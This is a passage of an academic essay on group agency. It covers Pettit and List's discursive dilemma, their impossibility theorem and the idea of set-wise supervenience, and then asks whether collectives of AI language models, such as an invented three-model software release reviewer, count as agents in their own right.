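The apes are better evidence against the claim that judgement requires other people than against the same claim about rule-following. They checked where the food was, which does not show that they could wonder whether they were classifying something correctly. An experiment closer to Blackburn's example would be to train apes to sort shapes, let them sort new ones in poor light, and see whether they went back to correct the piles when the light improved.

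## What must be true of a group for it to be an agent?

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara own the small company they work for. A customer who says that the company believes one of its machines is dangerous, or that it wants to cut its costs, may only be talking about the three owners. *Singularists* think such talk can never be about more than the individuals, because only single human beings are agents in their own right. The philosopher Anthony Quinton stated a view of this kind in 1975, when he wrote that to say the industrial working class is determined to resist laws against trade unions is to say that all or most industrial workers are. Pettit thinks singularism is false. He treats whether it is true as a third question about individuals and society, separate from whether social laws override people's agency and whether people need one another in order to think.

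Vertical individualism does not settle this third question. If no social force overrides the owners' reasons, the company can act only because its owners have reasons to act in its name. A singularist will say the owners are the only agents involved, and Pettit will say the company is an agent too, but neither has to believe in a force that moves the owners against their will.

Social holism doesn't settle whether a group is an agent either. People might depend on one another for the ability to think without forming a group that thinks, just as two chess players need each other for a match without forming a third player. An atomist could believe that a company was an agent even though its three founders had each learned to think alone on a desert island.

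### What an agent needs

Pettit's basic conditions for agency are modest. As Townsend (2013) describes them in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, an agent must have beliefs and desires, and be able to intervene in the world to satisfy its desires in light of its beliefs. List and Pettit's example is a robot that scans a table for fallen bottles and stands them up. The robot needs an internal state that registers where the bottles are, another that moves it to set them upright, and the machinery to lift them.

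An agent also has to do these things reasonably well, and Townsend lists three standards that Pettit applies. An agent's attitudes should fit the evidence, so if a test shows that a safety guard does not work, the company should stop believing that it works. Its attitudes should fit one another, so it should not believe both that the guard works and that it doesn't. And its actions should fit its attitudes, so if it wants a working guard and believes that a certain firm sells one, it should tend to buy that guard. Pettit thinks agents generally do better when they meet these standards. A company that occasionally fails to meet them can still be an agent, just as a person can.

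A singularist could accept all of this and add that a company's beliefs are just a tally of its members' beliefs. Pettit therefore adds a test for whether a group is an agent in its own right. A group fails the test if its attitude on each issue follows mechanically from its members' attitudes on that issue, as it does under majority voting, because a report of the group's attitude is then only shorthand for a report of theirs. His argument that some groups pass starts from a problem about voting.

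### The discursive dilemma

Legal scholars, among them Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, noticed the problem in courts. Suppose three judges must find a defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he breached it. One judge thinks there was a valid contract but no breach, another thinks there was a breach but no valid contract, and the third accepts both. A majority then accepts that there was a valid contract, and a majority accepts that there was a breach, but a majority also finds the defendant not liable. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, call the general problem a *discursive dilemma*, because it can affect any group that must judge several connected questions.

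One of their examples is a company whose employees own it, like Ann, Ben and Cara's. The owners have to decide whether to give up a pay rise in order to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that they should do so if and only if three things are true: the danger is serious (*p*), the guard would be effective (*q*), and they can bear the loss of pay (*r*). They then judge as follows:

| | *p* | *q* | *r* | *p* and *q* and *r* |
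|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | yes | no | yes | no |
| Ben | no | yes | yes | no |
| Cara | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

Each owner's judgments are consistent, but the four majority judgments cannot all be true. If the company adopted all of them, it would accept everything the owners had agreed was enough reason to buy the guard, and still conclude that it should not.

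This is not rare. With three people and three premises there are 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns of answers, and majority voting gives an inconsistent result in 42 of them, or about 8 per cent. In six of the 42, as in the table, nobody accepts the conclusion. If every answer were an independent coin toss, the proportion would approach 12.5 per cent in very large groups. These figures are only a rough guide, because real opinions are not random and people who agree on one question often agree on the next.

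The problem also arises when groups estimate quantities instead of answering yes-or-no questions. In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2026) point out that the averages or medians of members' estimates can be inconsistent. Suppose Ann expects the company to have £100,000 in income, £40,000 in costs and £60,000 in profit. Ben's figures are £80,000, £70,000 and £10,000, and Cara's are £60,000, £50,000 and £10,000. The median estimates are £80,000 in income, £50,000 in costs and £10,000 in profit, but £80,000 minus £50,000 is £30,000. Averages would be consistent here, but they can be inconsistent when one quantity is the product of two others. If one person expects to sell 100 items at £10 and another expects to sell 300 at £30, their average estimates are 200 items, a price of £20 and takings of £5,000, but 200 items at £20 would bring in only £4,000. Dietrich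 and List conclude that the median, though imperfect, does reasonably well overall.

The owners must overrule at least one majority. They could accept the majority's view of each premise and draw the conclusion that follows, but then the company would give up the pay rise against the wishes of all three. Or they could keep the vote on the conclusion and reject a premise that most of them believe. In List and Pettit's terms, a group that is fully responsive to its members on every question risks being irrational, so a group that ensures it is rational will sometimes have to overrule a majority.

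### The impossibility result

It is natural to suspect that majority voting is simply a poor rule and that a cleverer one would avoid the trouble. List and Pettit proved that a whole family of rules fails in the same way. They start with members whose own judgments are in perfect order. Each member's judgments are *complete*, which means that for every proposition on the agenda she accepts either the proposition or its negation. They are *consistent*, so that she never accepts both. And they are *deductively closed*, so that she accepts any proposition on the agenda that follows from others she accepts. The group's judgments are supposed to meet the same three requirements, and the rule for reaching them is supposed to satisfy three conditions:

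- *Universal domain*: the rule works for every possible combination of such members' judgments.
- *Anonymity*: if the members swap their sets of judgments among themselves, the group's judgments stay the same.
- *Systematicity*: the group's judgment on each proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and it depends on them in the same way for every proposition.

The theorem is that no rule can do all this if the group has at least two members and the agenda includes two separate propositions *P* and *Q*, the conjunction "*P* and *Q*", and its negation.

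Systematicity and anonymity together mean that only the number of a proposition's supporters matters, so if two propositions have equally many supporters, the group must accept both or neither. The proof uses a group of three in which the first member accepts both *P* and *Q*, the second accepts only *P*, and the third accepts only *Q*. Then *P*, *Q*, and "not both *P* and *Q*" each have two supporters, so the group must accept all three propositions or none of them. If it accepts all three, deductive closure requires it to accept the conjunction of *P* and *Q*, which contradicts "not both *P* and *Q*". If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept the conjunction, since it has not accepted the negation. But *P* follows from the conjunction, so the group must also accept *P*, which contradicts the assumption that it accepts none of the three.

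For larger odd numbers, one can add members in pairs, one who accepts both *P* and *Q* and one who rejects both. Each pair adds one supporter to each of the three propositions, so the argument still works. In an even-numbered group, half the members might accept the conjunction and half its negation. The group would then have to accept both or neither, both of which are ruled out.

The argument never mentions majorities. It applies equally to a rule that requires two-thirds support, or unanimity, or even a minority.

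### Ways out

Real companies and courts do reach decisions, so they must be giving something up. List and Pettit go through the options, which differ a good deal in how they bear on whether the group is an agent in its own right.

A group could give up universal domain and rely on its members' views being suitably similar. Suppose an odd number of members can stand in a line so that, on every proposition, those who accept it are all to one side of those who reject it. The person in the middle is then always in the majority, so majority voting gives the group her judgments, and they are as consistent as she is. Ann, Ben and Cara cannot line up in this way, because each is the only one to reject some premise and would have to stand at an end of the line, which has only two ends. Discussion might bring their views closer together, but a group that relies on such similarity is still just following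 its members issue by issue.

Giving up anonymity means letting some people count for more than others. If Cara decides everything, the company will reject the pay sacrifice because she cannot bear the loss. The company's views will be consistent as long as hers are, but they will just be her views. A singularist has no reason to object to such an agent.

A group can also give up completeness and accept only what nearly everyone accepts. Its judgments will be consistent if each requires the support of more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the members, where *k* is the number of propositions on the agenda, counting each proposition and its negation as one. In a firm of 100 people with four propositions to judge, each judgment needs at least 76 supporters. At most 24 people then oppose any accepted proposition, so even if the firm reaches a judgment on all four, at most 96 people oppose one or more of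 them. At least four people accept the whole set, and since their own judgments are consistent, so are the firm's. But a group that follows this rule will often have no view on a proposition. In a company of three, the rule requires unanimity, so the owners would agree not to buy the guard without agreeing on any reason.

List and Pettit also consider groups that tolerate inconsistency or refuse to accept what follows from their own judgments. They think such groups are so irrational that their judgments could hardly guide action.

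The remaining option is to give up systematicity. The owners could vote on *p*, *q* and *r* and let the results determine the conclusion, whatever they each think of it. This *premise-driven* rule treats the owners equally and works for every combination of their views, but the group has to agree on which propositions are the premises. An owner who is certain that the pay sacrifice is a mistake may start from that and infer that one of the premises must be false. If the owners can agree, the company will have a consistent set of views. That set need not match any owner's views, and the company's conclusion need not match the majority's.

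### Proposition-wise and set-wise supervenience

Singularists will want to know where a view that none of the owners holds could come from. List and Pettit (2006), in *Group agency and supervenience*, answer that a group's capacity to act like an individual agent must supervene on what its members contribute, but that it matters how. They distinguish two relations, which one can define by comparing two *profiles*, meaning two complete tables of the members' judgments:

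- *Proposition-wise supervenience*: if two profiles match in the members' judgments on a given proposition, the group's judgment on that proposition is the same in both.
- *Set-wise supervenience*: if two profiles match in all the members' judgments on all the propositions, the group's judgments are the same in both.

Here are two profiles for the company, which now uses the premise-driven rule. The first is from the discursive dilemma. The second differs only in that Cara has changed her mind about whether the guard would be effective.

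| | First profile: *p*, *q*, *r* | *p* and *q* and *r* | Second profile: *p*, *q*, *r* | *p* and *q* and *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | yes, no, yes | no | yes, no, yes | no |
| Ben | no, yes, yes | no | no, yes, yes | no |
| Cara | yes, yes, no | no | yes, no, no | no |
| Company | yes, yes, yes | **yes** | yes, no, yes | **no** |

All three owners reject the conjunction in both profiles, yet the company accepts it in the first and rejects it in the second, so proposition-wise supervenience fails. Set-wise supervenience holds because the rule calculates the company's judgments from the whole table, and the same table always gives the same result.

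These two profiles concern a single rule, and the 2002 theorem excludes other rules only if they treat every proposition alike. Some groups can have proposition-wise supervenience without contradicting themselves. Suppose the company accepts a premise or the conclusion if all three owners accept it, and otherwise accepts its negation. All three accept the conjunction exactly when all three accept every premise, so the company's judgments are always consistent. But a single doubter is then enough to commit the company to the view that the danger is *not* serious.

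This rule fails if the agenda also includes "*p* or *q*". Suppose Ann and Cara accept only *p* and Ben accepts only *q*. Everyone accepts "*p* or *q*", but the company rejects both *p* and *q*, so it has to reject "*p* or *q*". If all three had accepted *p*, everyone would still have accepted "*p* or *q*", but the company would have had to accept it too. The same votes on "*p* or *q*" would therefore have to produce opposite results. In *Propositionwise judgment aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2009) study which agendas allow a proposition-by-proposition rule, under conditions modelled on the economist Kenneth Arrow's work on voting. List and Pettit were therefore right to say only that a rational group's judgment on a proposition cannot *generally* be a function of its members' judgments on that proposition.

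### Group agents in an individualist's world

An ontological individualist need not be a singularist. A company that accepts a pay sacrifice every owner rejects doesn't threaten ontological individualism, because what the company accepts is settled by nine answers about *p*, *q* and *r*, all given by individuals. List and Pettit say their account preserves the individualistic view that group agency is nothing mysterious.

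The nine answers alone do not determine the company's views. A second company with the same profile might let the vote on the conclusion decide, and it would keep the pay rise. As with the club's election, the individualistic base therefore has to include the adoption of the rule and the votes people actually cast, which may differ from what they think. In the first profile, for example, Ann could keep her pay rise by pretending to believe that the danger is not serious. Individuals adopt the rule and cast the votes, so the company's views can still supervene globally on facts about individuals.

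If the owners agreed to count the danger as serious whenever the voltage in a cable exceeded some limit, the company's views could still depend partly on something other than people, as the debt does in Epstein's storm example. But singularists face the same difficulty, since a single person could make a similar promise.

Group agency is also compatible with vertical individualism. Ann thinks that the guard will be useless, but she gives up her pay rise because she agreed to follow the rule and wants the company to stick to its decisions. No law of companies overrides her reasons. Pettit can therefore consistently be a vertical individualist, a social holist and an opponent of singularism.

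### Is the group agent redundant?

Pettit wants his realism about group agents to avoid the problems he finds in two older versions, which Townsend describes. On the first, which goes back to Hobbes, people form a group agent by authorising somebody to speak and act for them all. Pettit calls this redundant realism, because we could restate all its claims about the group as claims about individuals. On the second, which he associates with Hegel, the group is animated by some force beyond its members, which Pettit finds intolerably mysterious.

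*How to be a redundant realist* (2012), part of a symposium on List and Pettit's book *Group Agency*, argues that they make an invalid inference. List and Pettit observe that group agents must often believe what few of their members believe, and that a group's belief in one proposition often depends on its members' attitudes to other propositions. They conclude that facts about group agents are not "readily reducible" to facts about individuals, and that one cannot predict the group facts from the individual ones. The paper objects that a group's belief in a proposition may depend quite neatly on its members' attitudes to the same proposition, as long as those attitudes are weaker than belief.

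Ann does not believe that the pay sacrifice is right, but she may be willing to let it stand as the company's view. Suppose Ben and Cara are willing too, and the company accepts whatever all three let stand. Its view on each issue then follows from its members' attitudes to that issue. The two profiles are not evidence against this, because they record only what the owners personally believe. Once Cara changes her mind about the guard, the owners no longer let the sacrifice stand, and the company no longer accepts it. The 2012 paper notes that theories of this kind are popular in work on joint belief and would explain why groups believe things that few of their members believe, yet List and Pettit never discuss them.

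List and Pettit could ask why the owners let the sacrifice stand in one profile but not in the other. Presumably they do so because of how the votes on *p*, *q* and *r* came out and because they want the company's views to be consistent. The owners' willingness to go along with the company's view, rather than the view itself, then depends on whole sets of judgments. This is a fair point about how the company works, but it does not establish irreducibility, since what the owners are willing to go along with, and why, are still facts about the owners.

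The premise-driven rule also makes trouble for irreducibility by itself. Write *n*(*p*) for the number of owners who accept *p*, and similarly for *q* and *r*. Then:

The company accepts the sacrifice if and only if *n*(*p*) ≥ 2, *n*(*q*) ≥ 2 and *n*(*r*) ≥ 2

This is a bridge law of the kind Nagel's account of reduction requires, and it is as short as the one for a majority among 101 voters. A reductionist still has to say what makes something a vote, but that problem arises even without group agents.

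The claim about prediction is no more convincing. Anyone who knows the nine answers and the rule can predict exactly what the company will accept. Someone who knows only that all three owners reject the sacrifice can't make that prediction, but a redundant realist can accept this. *How to be a redundant realist* similarly concludes that the claim is either false or uncontroversial.

So the argument from voting establishes less than non-redundant realism. It refutes Quinton's account, on which the company would reject the sacrifice because all its members do. A supplier who wants to know whether the company will buy a guard would be misled by asking each owner's opinion of the idea, and would do better to treat the company as having a view of its own. Whether that makes the company an agent *in its own right* depends on what the phrase requires. The company qualifies if its attitudes need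 only differ from Quinton's picture by not tracking its members' personal attitudes issue by issue, but the two profiles don't show that there are facts about the company that can't be stated in terms of individuals, which a stronger reading would require.

### Does group agency need set-wise supervenience?

Don Ross argues against the half of List and Pettit's view that was meant to reassure individualists. *Group doxastic rationality need not supervene on individual rationality* (2006; "doxastic" means "related to belief") begins with a comparison with Arrow, who proved that no voting rule can satisfy a short list of attractive conditions when a group has to rank three or more options. One of his conditions is that the group's ranking of any two options may depend only on how the members rank those two. Suppose one voter ranks *x* above *y* above *z*, another ranks *y* above *z* above *x*,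 and a third ranks *z* above *x* above *y*. By majority, *x* beats *y*, *y* beats *z*, and *z* beats *x*, so the pairwise results form a cycle.

Proposition-wise supervenience restricts a group in much the same way, by making it consider one proposition at a time. Ross thinks this explains why List and Pettit have an impossibility theorem for the proposition-wise relation but can derive none for the set-wise one. The premise-driven rule supports his explanation, since it uses the whole table and always gives a consistent answer in a group with an odd number of members.

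He then says there are empirical reasons to doubt that group agents need set-wise supervenience either. He thinks it is probably enough that a group's rationality and some of its members' behavioral dispositions affect each other systematically.

An example adapted from List and Pettit's 2002 paper illustrates how this might work. A political party announces in January that it will cut taxes and in June that it will spend more on defence, each time after a majority vote. It has also ruled out borrowing, so when it decides in September whether to cut other spending, its earlier promises commit it to the cuts. A second party's members have exactly the same opinions in September, but its June vote on defence failed by one, and the member who cast the deciding vote has since changed her mind. The second party has made no promise about defence, so it is not committed to cutting other spending.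 The two parties therefore have different commitments, even though their members' present judgments are the same on every question.

Here the party's judgments do not supervene on its members' current judgments, even set-wise. But there is plenty of feedback between the party and its members. The party's record puts pressure on members to defend what it has said or to propose that it change its mind, and what they do becomes part of the record.

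List and Pettit could restore set-wise supervenience by including the January and June votes in the members' contributions. An ontological individualist would accept this, because the base has to include history for other reasons. It might not satisfy Ross, who doubts that group agency requires any fixed function from members' judgments to the group's. Members who find an inconsistency sometimes argue it out and decide on the spot which earlier promise to break. The outcome may then depend on who was tired or who spoke last, neither of which is a judgment.

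They are still facts about individuals. Ross denies that a group's rationality has to supervene on its members' *rationality*. An individualist who believes in group agents can agree with him and still hold that everything the group does supervenes on everything its members do.

### Who makes the group an agent?

Pettit says that group agents are made, not born, and Townsend asks who makes them, comparing the discursive dilemma with a survey. A television station asks three viewers whether the Olympic diving should replace one of two programmes, *Game of Thrones* or *Mad Men*. Two want the diving to replace one or the other, two would keep *Game of Thrones*, and two would keep *Mad Men*. These majorities conflict in the same way as the company's, but nobody would call the viewers irrational, since they merely disagree with each other and a different pair makes up each majority.

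The dilemma cannot explain how the company became an agent if the company is already one. This is a problem for an obvious explanation of why the company's table is more than a record of disagreement, namely that the company, unlike the three viewers, is a single thing that ought to be consistent.

Pettit responds that the owners have a *joint intention*. Each intends that they run the company together and intends to do her part, each forms these intentions because the others seem to have them too, and they are all openly aware of this. Every owner then has her own reason to want a consistent decision about the guard, because the company cannot both buy it and not buy it. The viewers have no such reason, though Townsend remarks that the schedule would become their responsibility if they bought the station together.

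Townsend thinks this may account for the pressure to be consistent, but not for how people respond to that pressure. Adopting a new way of making decisions looks like something the *group* does, so it seems to require an agent that does not yet exist. He tentatively suggests that a group's standing as a person also depends on whether others recognise it as one.

The difficulty of adopting a rule seems less serious than he suggests. Ann can propose the premise-driven rule, Ben and Cara can agree to it, and then each of them can act on its results. This only requires each of the three to do something, as when three friends start meeting on Tuesdays. Recognition by others may well affect whether a company can sign contracts or answer for its debts. But a company could seemingly believe that a machine is dangerous, and fit a guard to it, before anyone outside had heard of the company.

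Rovane (2014), in *Group Agency and Individualism*, has a different worry about combining group agents with individualism. In her view, a group's achieving the rational unity that an agent needs typically prevents its human members from having that unity themselves. Ann's position partly illustrates this. When Ann orders the guard and teaches the others to use it, she reasons from the premise that the guard is effective, which the company accepts and she does not, so her work seems to be part of the company's reasoning rather than her own.

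Pettit can answer that Ann has no inconsistent beliefs. She believes that the guard is useless, that the company has decided to buy it, and that she ought to keep to the decision, and she acts on all three. This seems right for someone who goes home at five o'clock and can sell her share if she disagrees too often. It is less convincing for a monk or a soldier on campaign, whose order or army may leave him little to decide from his own point of view.

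## Which of these conditions would a collective of AI systems have to meet?

List and Pettit's example of a simple agent is a robot, so their account does not require the members of a group agent to be human. Programmers now often connect several language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, and have them divide up a task, comment on one another's work or vote. Such a collective might be an agent in its own right, or just several programs whose outputs another program combines.

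In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List, like Pettit, counts something as an agent if it has beliefs and desires and can act on them. Companies and sophisticated robots can both meet these conditions, and he suggests that a company is a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics. But he mostly compares groups of people with single AI systems. In a note, he observes that researchers who work on multi-agent systems tend to study how the agents interact, and less often ask whether the whole system becomes an agent. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) draws on his definition to distinguish individual from collective agency.

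The conditions are easy to meet. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, allows that we can interpret even a thermostat as meeting them, so almost any collective of AI systems that monitors something and responds to it will meet them too. It is harder to say when the agency belongs to the collective as well as to its parts.

List argues that we have provisional grounds for believing that a company is a group agent if we cannot explain what it does without treating it as one. Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, replies that analysing how the individuals in a group interact undermines this argument. Moen is writing about people, but his reply looks stronger for AI collectives. A programmer can log every message that passes between ten language models, while nobody has a complete record of what every employee of an oil company said and did.

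### Predicting the whole as one agent

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) defines a group as a collective agent if we can replace it with a single goal-directed agent in a model and still predict what the group does, even after somebody intervenes on its parts or surroundings. This test does not depend on whether a simpler explanation exists.

One of their examples is the actor-critic, a common design for programs that learn by trial and error. The actor chooses whichever action the critic scores highest, and the critic tries only to predict rewards accurately, so neither is trying to obtain rewards. Suppose that a good outcome pays 0.9 and a bad one 0.1. Action 1 leads to the good outcome 80 per cent of the time, and action 0 only 30 per cent. An accurate critic will give these scores:

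Action 1: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

Action 0: 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34

The actor therefore chooses action 1. If we swap the two payments, the scores become 0.26 and 0.66, and the actor switches to action 0. A single reward-maximizing agent would make the same choice as the actor in each case. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this match holds for every setting of the payments and probabilities in their model.

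They also simulated five countries, with 1,000 citizens between them, that each decided how much to pollute. After changing the citizens' preferences, they tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent. They compared the results with simply assuming that nothing had changed:

| How each country decides | Error if each country is one agent | Error if nothing changes |
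|---|---|---|
| Citizens report their preferences, with payments that reward honesty, and the country maximises total benefit | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| The median vote wins | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| One citizen, drawn at random, decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

The single-agent model works well for the first two methods and is worse than useless for the third. But a country that adopts the median vote on one number follows its citizens' views on that number, so by Pettit's test it is not an agent in its own right. A collective can therefore pass the predictive test without giving a singularist any reason to change her mind.

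Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looked for signs of integration in groups of language models. Ten copies of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken, each guessed a whole number, and the guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The copies could not see one another's guesses and did not know how many copies there were. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. Suppose the target is 200 and the total is 250. If every copy lowers its guess by 10, the total falls to 150, and if every copy then raises its guess by 10, the total returns to 250. To succeed, the copies have to respond differently from one another.

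Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The first contained only the rules. The second also gave each copy a character, with a name, an occupation and a personality. The third added an instruction to think about what the other players might do. He measured how much information the current guesses of three members jointly contained about the group's next error. They contained essentially none with the first two prompts, but clearly contained some with the third (*p* = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴). Riedl describes the groups with the third prompt as stable, integrated and goal-directed.

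But those groups did not solve the puzzle significantly more often than the others. Riedl also tested whether a group's total error predicts its own future better than the members' guesses do. Only about 3.5 per cent of individual groups passed, fewer than the roughly 5 per cent expected by chance, although the pooled result for all the groups was highly significant. He also used only one task. The experiment is good evidence that a sentence in a prompt can change how well the members' behaviour fits together, but List would not call that group agency. He says that when villagers cooperate to provide a public good, they are still the only agents.

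### Three models decide on a release

None of these experiments tests whether a collective can hold a view that its members reject, but an invented example can test this. Three language models, A, B and C, check each new version of a program before it goes to customers. They judge whether it works, whether it is secure, and whether to release it. Their instructions are to release a version if and only if it works and is secure.

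| | Works | Secure | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no | no |
| C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

This is the discursive dilemma again, and Dietrich and List mention combining the inputs of several AI agents as a problem of this general kind. Suppose the system adopts all three majority views and acts on the last one. It can still block releases reliably, and we might even find it useful to predict its behavior by treating it as a single agent. But its views contradict one another, and each is just the models' majority answer to the same question.

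Now the programmer adds a repair step that checks whether the three majorities are consistent and, if they are not, keeps the first two and changes the third to match. The system therefore releases this version, although two of the three models voted against it. If C had also judged the program insecure, the votes on release would have been the same, but a majority would have judged the program insecure and the system would have held it back. So the models' votes on release no longer determine whether the system releases the program, but their answers to all the questions together do. This is set-wise supervenience without proposition-wise supervenience.

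By Pettit's test, only the repaired system can have a view of its own. A few lines of code make the difference, which suggests that the test is undemanding. Passing it doesn't establish that facts about the system are irreducible, since we can state its rule in one line, as we could for the company of three owners: the system releases a version if and only if at least two models classify it as working and at least two classify it as secure.

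Passing the test does not make the system wise either. A cautious programmer might prefer the opposite repair, which keeps the vote against release and withdraws the claim that the program is secure. The system's view on security, rather than its view on release, would then depart from the reviewers' votes on that question. Both repairs make the system's views consistent, but the original repair sends customers a program that two of its three reviewers voted against releasing.

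The repaired views also have to guide what the system does. Suppose the code records "secure", but the part of the system that writes to customers never reads the record and tells them that security is doubtful. The repair has then changed only the record. For the system to act on the view, the customer notice has to be based on it, and a later test that finds a leak has to be able to change it.

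In practice, another language model may do the repairing. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) includes prompts that tell a representative model to turn all the members' answers into "a single, coherent conclusion". Unlike a fixed rule, that model could disregard the answers and give the conclusion it would have given anyway. The collective's view would then be that model's view, as the company's would be Cara's if she decided everything. One could check for this by changing the members' answers and seeing whether the conclusion changes.

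Singularists hold that only humans are agents, so a single robot agent would refute them. The repaired system is relevant to a narrower view, that only the individual models are agents. Someone who holds this view must treat "the system accepts that this version should go out" as a claim about the models' answers and the code. As the one-line rule shows, she can do that, but she cannot treat the sentence as a claim that most of the models accept the release.

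### What fixes the collective's behaviour?

The models' answers do not determine what the system does, because the same answers lead to a release under one repair rule and not under the other. The supervenience base therefore has to include the code. In the company, the rule was a fact about individuals because the owners had agreed to it. But the three models may have no information about the repair step, so even a complete description of them might not include it.

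Prompts belong in the supervenience base too. In *Agents that Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied teams of language models with different roles. On a set of simulated office tasks, rewriting the prompts of up to three team members without changing the models raised the success rate by 10.5 to 15 percentage points. Replacing up to three of the models and keeping their prompts raised it by 1.5 to 6.5 points. A list of the models in a team therefore leaves out something that affects what the team does. The comparison does not show that prompts matter more than models, because the researchers had optimised the new prompts for the task but not the replacement models.

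The same is true of memory. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had a language model carry out a series of connected tasks, such as buying parts that had to fit together. Partway through, they replaced it with another model that received its full history, and they kept the surrounding code fixed. When a larger model took over from a smaller one, it mentioned the budget and checked its work less often than it usually did, almost as rarely as the smaller model. When a smaller model took over from a larger one, its success rate at shopping rose by about 35 percentage points.

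Part of that gain may have come from inheriting better purchases. But when Choi and colleagues compared only runs with the same earlier successes and failures, a stronger predecessor still helped and a weaker one still hurt. Their experiments concern one agent over time, but if three release reviewers share a record of past decisions, we should expect the record to affect how they judge the next version.

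The base must also include how many models there are and how they interact. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found that interaction among language models can magnify a bias, create a new one or overturn the models' individual preferences. These effects did not grow in proportion to group size. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026) similarly traces some failures to the steps between what one agent observes and what the collective acts on. It also warns that designers often change roles, voting, memory and models all at once, which makes it hard to tell which change repaired a failing group.

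All of this is consistent with the idea that facts about the members and their arrangement, including code, prompts and stored files, fix what an AI collective does. But ontological individualism is a claim about people, and List points out that an AI system's attitudes and actions do not supervene on those of any human beings. Its designers and operators only influence it causally.

We can use the release system to turn this remark into a counterexample. A language model's output is often partly random, so B's output could differ between two worlds in which everybody has always thought and done the same things. Suppose that one night, while the staff are asleep, B calls a program secure in one world and insecure in the other, so the system releases it only in the first. The company had promised a client a release by that date, and nobody ever looks at what the system did. The company has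 then kept its promise in the first world and broken it in the second, although the worlds do not differ in any fact about people.

This case parallels Epstein's storm example, with a computer in place of the hurricane. The problem does not depend on group agency, since a single language model with the power to release software would also create it, as would a machine that tossed a coin. An individualist who wants to keep the supervenience claim has to include AI systems and their code in the base, and then decide whether the resulting view is still individualism. With that wider base, she can accept a collective of models as an agent as easily as she can accept a company as one.

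### Replacing a member

A company can keep its plans when employees leave. List (2023), in *Do group agents have free will?*, adds that it can remain responsible for a past wrong after its managers and staff have changed. If an AI collective is an agent in a similar sense, some of its attitudes should persist when a model is replaced. In the release example, replacing B need not erase the record that an earlier version was secure, and the rule for settling contradictions stays in place.

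Whether a real collective keeps behaving the same way after a member is replaced depends on the replacement. Lu and colleagues replaced models in a team that wrote computer programs, keeping the roles, prompts and tools the same. The team succeeded on 68.25 per cent of tasks with one model replaced, but on only 57.75 per cent with four replaced.

A team of AI systems that have adapted to one another can perform worse when one is replaced, even by a stronger system. In *TeamTR* (2026), researchers trained three language models together and then replaced the smallest with a larger, newer one. The team's score on a set of competition mathematics problems immediately fell by 18 per cent, then gradually recovered. The drop largely disappeared when the researchers adjusted the new model on 500 sample contexts before adding it to the team. Human teams do something similar when they train a new colleague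 before she starts.

A collective can be an agent even if replacing a member changes its behaviour, since companies also change when they hire new people. We should therefore ask whether particular attitudes survive a replacement. Lu and colleagues examined a medical system in which models play roles such as specialist and safety reviewer. Replacing the models behind three of the roles left the system's diagnostic accuracy unchanged but raised its score on a test of medical ethics by 4 percentage points, a difference that checking only the diagnoses would have missed.

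Some patterns in groups of models are robust in the way that some social conditions are. According to *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), groups of language models in a repeated cooperation game can reproduce the way cooperation develops in human groups, even though the individual models do not behave quite like individual people. But different families of models produced markedly different levels of cooperation, so only a test can show whether a pattern will survive a change from one company's model to another's.

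### Copies, and members that are not agents

Three copies of the same model, though a convenient way to fill the three places in the release system, do not form a group agent in its own right if they receive the same information and always give the same answers. This is true even with the same code that made A, B and C a group agent. The copies can never produce a contradiction, so the repair step is never needed, and the system's view on each question is simply the model's view.

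In practice, copies can differ, because of random choices or because they receive different information. Suppose that each reviewer has an 80 per cent chance of saying that a version works and, independently, an 80 per cent chance of saying that it is secure. If the three reviewers are also independent of one another, the majorities will contradict one another whenever one reviewer accepts both claims, another accepts only the first and the third accepts only the second. The probability of this is:

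6 × 0.64 × 0.16 × 0.16 ≈ 0.098

The repair step would then operate on about one version in ten. If the reviewers were copies that gave identical answers on nine versions out of ten and answered independently on the rest, it would operate on only about one in a hundred.

Copying also reduces the accuracy of majority voting. If three independent reviewers are each right 80 per cent of the time, their majority is right about 90 per cent of the time, whereas three copies that always give the same answer are right only 80 per cent of the time. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) describes a proof by Estornell and Liu that majority voting can systematically lock in wrong answers when the models' errors are highly correlated. In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner (2026) found that groups of language models had about a third of the diversity of perspectives found in human assemblies.

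The number of separate judgments in a system therefore matters more than the number of models it runs. Riedl's groups each consisted of ten copies of one model, but the copies' behavior varied more when he gave them characters, and more still when he told them to think about the other players. Three copies of a release reviewer may disagree as usefully as three different models would if one reads the test results, another the program's code and a third customer complaints.

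The members need not be agents. A person is an agent, though her brain cells presumably are not. But Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, under certain technical conditions, a group is at most trivially an agent if every component follows a fixed policy that never adjusts to how the rest of the world works. This standard of agency is stricter than List's definition, since a thermostat with a fixed setting would fail it.

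Vertical individualism doesn't apply to a collective whose members have no beliefs or desires, because a social law would have nothing in them to override. If the members do have beliefs and desires, we can extend Pettit's claim to them and ask whether the collective overrides those beliefs and desires. When the repair step releases a version that B voted against, B has still judged the program insecure and voted accordingly, so it has lost a vote, as people often do. Unlike Ann, who followed the company's decision because she had agreed to the rule, B has agreed to nothing, but its agreement is unnecessary because the code acts on the votes after B has cast them.

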